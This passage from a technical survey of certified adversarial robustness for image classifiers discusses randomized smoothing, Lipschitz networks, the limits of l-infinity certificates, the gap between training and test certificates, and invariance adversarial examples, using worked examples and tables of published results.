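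The vote share p has a slope of at most about 0.4/σ. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, dividing the lead over 0.5 by this limit gives a radius of 0.50, compared with 0.64 from σΦ⁻¹(p). Even a unanimous vote would give a radius of only 0.63, whereas σΦ⁻¹(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. As with Lipschitz networks, transforming the score can enlarge the certified radius without moving the decision boundary.

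### A step with an exact certificate

Suppose a base classifier on the real line predicts the positive class above 0 and the negative class below it. Its score is a step function with infinite slope at the boundary. If the input is 1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5, the classifier labels a noisy copy negative only when the noise is below −1, which is two standard deviations below the mean. The positive class therefore has a vote share of 0.977, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1, exactly the true distance to the boundary.

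The table compares three score functions that all have this boundary.

| Score | Value at 1 | Slope at 1 | Steepest slope | First-order distance to the boundary | Radius from the steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier (−1 or 1) | 1 | 0 | Infinite | Infinite | 0 |
| Vote share minus 0.5 | 0.477 | 0.108 | 0.798 | 4.4 | 0.60 |
| Φ⁻¹(vote share) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first-order explanation, applied to the base classifier, implies that no perturbation can change the prediction. It overestimates the distance to the boundary by a factor of more than four when applied to the vote share. It is correct only for the third score, because that score is proportional to the signed distance from the boundary.

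The scores clip(kx, −1, 1) from earlier have the same sign as the step, so they produce the same votes for every k. Their slope-based certificates shrink as 1/k, but smoothing certifies a radius of 1 for all of them. Even infinite steepness between the classes therefore does not reduce the smoothed classifier's certified radius in this example.

The noise level σ does not affect the exact radius either, because a smaller σ raises Φ⁻¹(p) in proportion. It matters when we have to estimate p from samples. With 100,000 copies, σ = 0.5 typically certifies a radius of about 0.99, but σ = 0.1 can certify at most 0.38.

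Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a linear classifier in any number of dimensions does not move its boundary, and that the certified radius equals the input's distance to that boundary. For other base classifiers, smoothing usually moves the boundary.

### A robust vote from a fragile network

Suppose the base classifier predicts the positive class everywhere except between 0.94 and 0.96. At x = 1, it has an adversarial example just over 0.04 away. With noise of 0.5, about 1.6% of the noisy copies of x fall in that interval, so the smoothed classifier certifies a radius of 1.07. The smoothed classifier actually predicts the positive class on the whole line, because at most about 1.6% of any input's noisy copies fall in the interval.

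The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier can remain as fragile as before. Averaging can also reduce accuracy, because it would erase the gap even if those inputs really belonged to the negative class. Cohen and colleagues saw this trade-off on ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell from 67% with noise of 0.25 to 44% with noise of 1.

The base classifier also has to recognize very noisy images. A colour image with 224 pixels a side has 150,528 values, so noise of 0.5 per value has an l2 length of about 194. That is about a hundred times the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 copies at this noise level. Ordinary training images don't contain this noise, so Cohen and colleagues added it during training.

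Salman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base classifier, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy. To find their adversarial examples, they averaged the base network's class probabilities over noisy copies of the input and followed the gradient of the resulting loss. With a single noisy copy, this attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network, but it improved as they added copies, up to about 128.

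### The gradient of the vote share

If small gradients made a smoothed classifier robust, measuring the gradient should allow much larger certified radii. In *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) derive the largest radius that can be certified from the vote share and the length of its gradient.

For a given vote share, a linear base classifier has the largest possible gradient and the smallest certified radius. A smaller gradient increases the radius, but only by a limited amount. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and a vote share of 0.9, the radius is 0.64 for the largest possible gradient and 0.82 for a zero gradient. A first-order estimate would put the boundary infinitely far away for a zero gradient.

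A zero gradient helps so little because it may result from two effects cancelling. The worst case is an input midway between two parallel boundaries, with 5% of the noisy copies beyond each. Moving towards either boundary loses votes on one side and gains them on the other, so the vote share has zero gradient at the input even though both boundaries are only 0.82 away.

Measuring the gradient also takes many samples. Levine and colleagues' estimator needs a number proportional to the number of input values, though they report that a concurrent method needs a number proportional to the square root of the number of input values. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) finds that the gradient can extend the certified region further in some directions than in others. The l2 radius still depends on the direction in which the region extends least, which is directly against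 the gradient.

The direction of the gradient has a more visible effect. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 with noise of 0.5 and repeatedly changed images in the direction that raised a chosen class's score, estimating each gradient by averaging over 20 noisy copies. The images came to look like the chosen class, as they also do with adversarially trained networks. With an ordinary network, the same procedure produced changes that looked like noise.

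When the noise level σ was high, the procedure tended to draw a single object of the chosen class, while at a low σ it scattered parts of such objects across the image. Kaur and colleagues conclude that these recognizable gradients may be a general property of robust classifiers, but they do not establish the cause.

Their evidence is about the appearance of gradients, whereas the first-order explanation is about their size. The changes had an l2 length of 40, more than 20 times the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 noisy copies at this noise level. The smoothed network differed from the ordinary one both in being smoothed and in having a base network trained on noisy images.

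### When the base network's slope matters

The standard certificate does not depend on how steep the base network is. In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) show that a less steep base network can help in two ways.

The first is statistical. If a base network's output has a slope of at most L, its variance under the noise is at most σ²L². Lower variance makes the average easier to estimate, so the same number of copies can certify a larger radius. This argument requires averaging continuous outputs such as class probabilities, because hard votes jump between 0 and 1 at the decision boundary.

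The second is a tighter slope limit. For outputs between 0 and 1, the slope of the average is at most

L × erf(1/(2√2·Lσ)),

where erf is the error function. This is never more than L or about 0.4/σ, the limits that the base network and the noise impose separately. With σ = 0.5, the noise alone gives a limit of 0.80. A base network with L = 0.8 lowers it to 0.63, while one with L = 10 lowers it by only about 0.2%. The base network's slope therefore matters only if it is already about as small as the noise would make it.

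Delattre and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with a slope limit of 5, certifying it by dividing margins by slopes. At a radius of 0.25, certified accuracy was 27.2% using the network's own limit, 28.2% using the limit from the noise, and 39.1% using the combined limit.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that smoothed classifiers resist attacks better than their certificates guarantee partly because the certificates don't account for the base network's local slope. The radius formula has to hold for the worst base classifier that could produce the observed votes, but networks trained on noisy images tend to have smaller slopes around the data than that worst case.

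### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, at four l2 radii, using the best noise level for each radius. The 2023 results come from a vision transformer that classifies each copy after a diffusion model removes the noise.

| Method | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) | 69.8 | 53.9 | 27.4 | 14.3 |

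Most of the improvement comes from the base classifier. With the standard certificate, the same denoiser and transformer had already reached 69.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 51.6% at a radius of 1. Transformers can be used as base classifiers because smoothing does not require the base network to have a finite Lipschitz constant.

At a radius of 1, the best smoothed classifier certifies more than twice as many images as the LipNeXt network trained for that radius. But smoothing needs many passes through the network per image and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, while a Lipschitz network gives a deterministic one in a single pass. Brau and colleagues consider these two drawbacks a strong obstacle to using smoothing in practice.

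*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation by replacing the network with a linear approximation around the input and calculating how the noise affects that approximation. It reports certified accuracies of 76% to 86% on CIFAR-10 at l1 radii between 0.5 and 3, where earlier methods reached at most 70%. These figures are not comparable with guarantees based on actual votes because, like the first-order explanation, they depend on how closely the linear approximation matches the network, and the noise moves the copies far from the input around which the approximation is made.

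### Limits for l-infinity perturbations

Smoothing is much weaker against attackers who can change every pixel. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, show why with a base classifier that adds up all d input values and compares the sum with a threshold. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the same direction, the sum changes by εd. The random noise, which has a standard deviation of σ per value, mostly cancels out, so its sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. The attacker can therefore change the vote with an ε of only a few times σ/√d.

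For a vote share of 0.9 and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5, the certified l-infinity radius is 2.9/255 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4/255 on a 224×224 ImageNet image. Other kinds of independent noise would not help much, because a sum of many independent values is close to normally distributed. Uniform noise is worse, because its largest certifiable radius shrinks as 1/d.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), Blum, Dick and colleagues extend the result to noise that is not independent between pixels. Any noise that guarantees a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier must have variance that grows in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. They conclude that certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d is almost the best smoothing can do.

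That conversion works well at small radii. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, compared with 65.08% for AD-CERT, the best of the interval-based networks in the previous section. At 8/255, which requires an l2 radius of about 1.74, their best networks certified about 25% of images, well below SortNet's 40.39%.

Blum and colleagues expect the necessary noise to obscure the content of large images. However, Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging every 4×4 block divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. The base classifier can then tolerate four times as much noise, which quadruples the certified l2 radius. Since √d also quadruples, the l-infinity radius stays the same. The noise variance has grown in proportion to d, as the theorem requires, but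 the image's content is still recognizable after averaging.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on certified l2 radii as evidence that smoothing gets weaker in high dimensions. The bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a fraction p of the noise. For Gaussian noise, however, this ball has a radius of about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ for images of any size.

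All these limits apply to certificates that use only the votes. According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), exceeding the limits requires more information about the base classifier than its accuracy under noise. One method that collects such information is about 100 times slower than the standard certificate.

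## Test inputs and perturbations that certificates do not cover

Training can flatten a network around its training images, but a new image may fall between those flat regions, where the score is steep. If steepness at new images causes mistakes, the first-order explanation would apply to those mistakes even in a network that is flat around all its training data.

### Gradients at training and test images

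Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tracked the loss gradients of networks during training on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. The mean gradient norm fell on training images but rose on test images. The gap grew in proportion to √d, so they suggest that networks tend to return to the gradients they had before training when inputs are away from the training data. From about epoch 40, test loss and vulnerability both rose while accuracy on clean images was still improving, so stopping training early worked as a defence.

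The loss gradient also depends on how often and how confidently the network is wrong, which complicates this result. Suppose a two-class score has slope 1 everywhere and every image is 3 units from the boundary. The classifier gets all the training images right and 10% of the test images wrong. The table shows the mean size of the loss gradient before and after doubling the scores.

| | Training images | Test images |
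|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.047 | 0.14 |
| Doubled scores | 0.005 | 0.20 |

Doubling the scores reproduces the pattern without moving the decision boundary. Béthune and colleagues showed that scores tend to grow during training, so this growth may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because rescaling the scores doesn't change any predictions, yet attacks on test images succeeded more often as training went on.

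Yang and colleagues measured the slope of the network's outputs instead of the loss. For each test image, they searched the perturbation ball for the point where the outputs changed most per unit of distance from the image, then averaged these rates of change across images. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at an l-infinity radius of 0.031, with accuracy in percent under a ten-step PGD attack. TRADES is similar to adversarial training, with an adjustable weight on keeping the outputs steady within the ball.

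| Training | Slope at test images | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 426 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient penalty | 28.5 | 25.3 | 21.3 |
| Adversarial | 26.2 | 93.5 | 43.5 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 28.0 | 88.3 | 43.7 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 13.1 | 91.2 | 48.6 |

The ordinary network is by far the steepest and the most fragile, as the first-order explanation predicts. But the gradient-penalty network and the TRADES network with weight 1 have almost the same slope, and the TRADES network correctly classifies twice as many test images under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, the TRADES network is steeper but more robust, with a slope of 2,145 and 79.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 887 and 62.1% for the gradient-penalty network. These slopes don't account for the margin, the other quantity that determines robustness.

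Under attack, the robust methods are also only about half as accurate on test images as on training images. Yang and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with dropout. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES with weight 3 cut the gap from 33 to 8 percentage points, halved the slope and raised test accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, dropout increased the slope from 26.2 to 31.6. The gap narrowed by six points, but only because accuracy on attacked training images fell. Test accuracy under attack hardly changed.

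### The same gap without steep regions

These comparisons don't show whether steepness causes the failures, because each training method changes both the slope and the decision boundary. Networks with a slope limit provide a cleaner test, because they aren't steep at any image, including new ones.

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 and certified them at an l2 radius of 36/255. One convolutional network was certifiably robust on 93% of the training images but only 62% of the test images. In another experiment, they trained for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, using a loss that encouraged larger margins. A fully connected network trained this way was certifiably robust on almost every training image even at a radius of 1, but it did much worse on test images at every radius.

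The slope limit is the same for training and test images, so the test images that lack certificates must have small margins or wrong predictions. A large margin at a training image keeps the decision boundary away from that image but doesn't guarantee that the boundary is far from a new one.

A steep score is harmless at a new input if the boundary is far enough away. At x = 0.005, the score clip(100x, −1, 1) has value 0.5 and slope 100, while the score x has value 0.005 and slope 1. Both give the same prediction, and the boundary is 0.005 away for each. The first-order estimate of this distance, the score divided by the slope, is exact for both.

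Prach and Lampert also trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture with different loss settings. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified images, and another gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. A network with the slope limit can therefore classify new images accurately without providing useful certificates for them.

### Why robust classifiers need more data

Prach and Lampert attribute the gap mainly to a shortage of training data. They prove that for any training set size, there are tasks where an accurate classifier is easy to learn but a robust one is impossible to learn, even though a perfect robust classifier exists.

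In one construction, every input coordinate except the last is randomly −1 or 1, and a fixed rule assigns a class to each combination of these values. The last coordinate is δ for one class and −δ for the other, where δ is very small. A classifier can therefore determine the class from the last coordinate with perfect accuracy, but an attacker can erase that information with a perturbation of size δ. A robust classifier has to learn the rule for the other coordinates, and that rule has no pattern that would let the classifier generalize.

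With 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the construction needs only 23 coordinates. The first 22 have about 4.2 million combinations, so the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Any learning method can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is below 51%.

Steepness does not cause this failure. The fragile classifier can use the last coordinate as its score, which has a slope of 1 and a margin of δ. Inputs of different classes are at least 2 apart, so Yang and colleagues' construction, described earlier, gives a perfect robust classifier that also has a slope of 1 but has a margin of 1.

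CIFAR-10 has some of the same properties. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 of the 3,072 components left 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on what remained reached 85% test accuracy. A 1-Lipschitz network certified only 9% of the training images, because the remaining differences between images are too small to produce the required margins.

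The directions with the most variation had the opposite problem. Using only the first 16 components, which contain 72% of the variance, a 1-Lipschitz network certified 64% of training images but only 31% of test images. An ordinary network reached only 43% test accuracy with these components, so they contain little information that carries over to new images. When Prach and Lampert combined the first 16 components with those after the 512th, the ordinary network reached 86% test accuracy, but the 1-Lipschitz network certified only 35% of test images.

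They also trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes through the smaller subsets to keep the total computation the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points. Training for longer on the same images helped much less, and the benefit levelled off. With more data, a new image is more likely to have a close neighbour of the same class, but the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks slowly. They estimate that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would need at least 10³¹ images for new images to have neighbours at a distance of about 1.

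### Just beyond the certified radius

A certificate guarantees nothing beyond its radius. For example, a steep classifier with score clip(100x, −1, 1) and a gentle one with score x both have their decision boundary at x = 0, so an input at x = 1 is 1 unit from it. After the input moves 0.99 towards the boundary, the steep score is still 1 and the gentle score is 0.01. After it moves 1.01, the scores are −1 and −0.01. If the logistic function is used to convert scores to probabilities, the steep classifier then assigns 73% to the wrong class and the gentle one about 50%.

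When a classifier's score changes gradually, its margin shrinks steadily as the input approaches the decision boundary, so a small margin provides a warning. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes Lipschitz networks that use the margin to abstain when an input is too close to the boundary. The prediction can still flip right at the certified radius, as it does when the score is a signed distance function.

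Accuracy often falls quickly once perturbations exceed the size used in training. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues trained MNIST networks against l-infinity attacks of different sizes. The table gives the networks' accuracy in percent under PGD.

| Size used in training | Attack of 0.3 | Attack of 0.4 |
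|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 92 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 93 | 90 |

On CIFAR-10 the decline is more gradual. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) gives results for a network trained at 8/255, with 87% accuracy on clean images. Under attack, its accuracy was 53% at 8/255, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255. The true robust accuracy may be lower than these attacks show.

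*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an MNIST classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so perturbations well below 0.5 change almost nothing after rounding. The score stays flat up to 0.5 and then jumps. Above 0.5, accuracy can collapse because an attacker can choose the rounded value of every pixel and turn the image into any other.

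If accuracy falls sharply once perturbations exceed the size used in training, many images have a decision boundary just beyond that size. This can happen even when the network's score changes slowly with the input, so the fall doesn't prove that the network is steep. Adversarial training penalizes only mistakes within the training size, so it doesn't directly push the boundary further away.

Testing at a single perturbation size can hide such a fall. The MNIST networks trained at 0.3 and 0.4 look almost equally robust when tested at 0.3. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 publications on adversarial robustness at three leading conferences had results for only one size. It recommends plotting the error rate against the perturbation size. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) estimates such curves with attacks that search for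 the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image.

### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make deployed systems secure, mainly because certificates can hold for wrong predictions, so an adversarial example can have its own certificate. With the score x, an attacker might move a positive input from 0.3 to −0.5. The classifier then labels it negative and certifies that wrong label within a radius of 0.5. Someone who sees only the altered input can't tell from the certificate that an attack occurred.

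However, this attacker had to move the input by 0.8. If attackers can only move inputs by less than 0.5, the original input lies inside the certified ball around the altered one, so both get the same prediction. The certificate then shows that no attack of this kind has changed the prediction, although the prediction may have been wrong from the start. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates guarantee constant predictions against attackers with a known limit. Their objection applies to attackers who exceed the limit or make changes that the certificate doesn't cover, such as rotating an image or making changes limited under a different norm.

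Cullen and colleagues point out that certified radii are often too small to rule out invisible perturbations. The radius is also hard to interpret, because a ball of radius 2 might contain a whole dataset or no other example. Knowing the radius can help attackers, since they need not search inside the certified ball. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

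More broadly, they worry that words like "guarantee" create a false sense of security that leads system owners to neglect other protections. They consider the reply that any improvement in robustness is still useful, but think the false confidence may outweigh the benefit. They offer no measurements of how users respond to certificates.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates as a way out of the cycle in which researchers propose defences and others, such as Athalye and colleagues, break them. No attack can defeat a valid certificate within its radius. The paper also argues that accuracy, robustness and certifiability may not be fundamentally in conflict, and that certified training is a promising way to learn robust models. The security critique shows that certificates are easy to misread and cover few of the attacks a real system faces, but it doesn't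 make the guarantee itself any less reliable.

### Flat scores where the true label changes

Certified robustness relies on the assumption that every image in the ball has the same true label. If that is false, a certified network must misclassify some image in the ball. When a small change alters an input's true label but not the network's prediction, Tramèr and colleagues call the changed input an invariance adversarial example.

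Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task whose two classes are spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 around the origin in 500 dimensions. Their classifier ignores ten of the coordinates and compares the length of the vector formed by the other 490 with a threshold. It is almost 100% accurate on test data, and its score has a slope of 1. But moving a typical point on the inner sphere by about 0.7 in the ignored coordinates takes it to the outer sphere without changing the score.

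No theory based on large gradients predicts this error, because the gradient in the ignored directions is zero. The first-order explanation correctly implies that the prediction won't change. The prediction becomes wrong because the true label changes, and a network's gradients contain no information about that. The nearly constant random networks described earlier also miss every change of label. Small gradients alone don't explain the error either, because a good classifier should ignore most changes to an image, so we also need to know which changes alter the label.

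Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this happens within the perturbation sizes used for MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for a similar training digit of a different class, allowing small rotations, shifts and resizing. It then blended the test digit towards this target as far as the l-infinity limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Neither method used the network under test.

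Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. Everyone agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

The researchers compared these labels with the predictions of a certified network by Zhang and colleagues. The network's certificates prove at least 87% accuracy against the original labels on MNIST test images at a radius of 0.4.

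| Altered digits | Digits with a new label, according to people | Certified network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, 0.3 | 21% | – |
| By hand, 0.3 | 26% | – |
| Automatic, 0.4 | 37% | 63% |
| By hand, 0.4 | 88% | 12% |

At 0.4, the two percentages in each row add up to 100, as they would if the network always kept the original label. It kept that label for 96% of the automatically altered digits. The certificates are mathematically correct, but they certify the wrong answer for many of these images. The sample of hand-altered digits is small, and their maker chose the changes to create new digits, so 12% is not an estimate of accuracy on ordinary images.

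Robust networks also did worse than ordinary ones on the images with a new label. On digits altered automatically with perturbations of size 0.4, an undefended network matched the human label 51% of the time, compared with 16% for a network adversarially trained at 0.3. Training against larger perturbations reduced agreement with people, and even networks trained at sizes below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. Robustness mostly disappears beyond the perturbation size used in training, but the networks' insensitivity to real changes extends further.

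A network can be too robust and still do well on test data because the data lack examples that would expose the problem. For instance, Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST, even though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. An l-infinity perturbation of 0.4 leaves this feature useful for prediction, so robust training can favour it. When the researchers randomly rotated and shifted digits during training, their networks agreed with people more often, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

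The closest MNIST training images from different classes are 0.737 apart, so Yang and colleagues' construction gives a classifier that is robust up to a distance of about 0.37. But people gave new labels to more than a fifth of the altered digits at a distance of only 0.3. So although the construction is correct for the images in the dataset, it can mislabel recognizable digits that lie between them.

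### Is the ball too large?

One reply is that these errors come from a badly chosen ball rather than from robustness itself. The ball contains no invariance adversarial examples if its radius is smaller than the smallest change that alters the image's true label. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* similarly recommends choosing perturbation sizes to suit the dataset.

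The reply works well for the radii that researchers currently certify on CIFAR-10. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used l-infinity perturbations of 0.125 (about 32/255, or four times the usual 8/255) to visibly change CIFAR-10 images, and noted that perturbations of this size could truly change an image's class. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to perturbations large enough to test the problem. They expect the same errors on other datasets once networks become robust enough on them.

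A smaller ball, however, leaves out larger changes that people would ignore. In an example from Jacobsen and colleagues, an l2 change of 24.3 to a photograph of a tennis ball is almost invisible, while a change of 23.2 replaces the tennis ball with a strawberry. Any l2 ball around the original photograph that is large enough to include the first change also includes the second. The right radius also varies between images, since some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than others.

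A distance measure would avoid this conflict if images with the same label were always closer to each other than to images with a different label. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a measure and one example of each class, we could label any new image perfectly by choosing the class of the nearest example.
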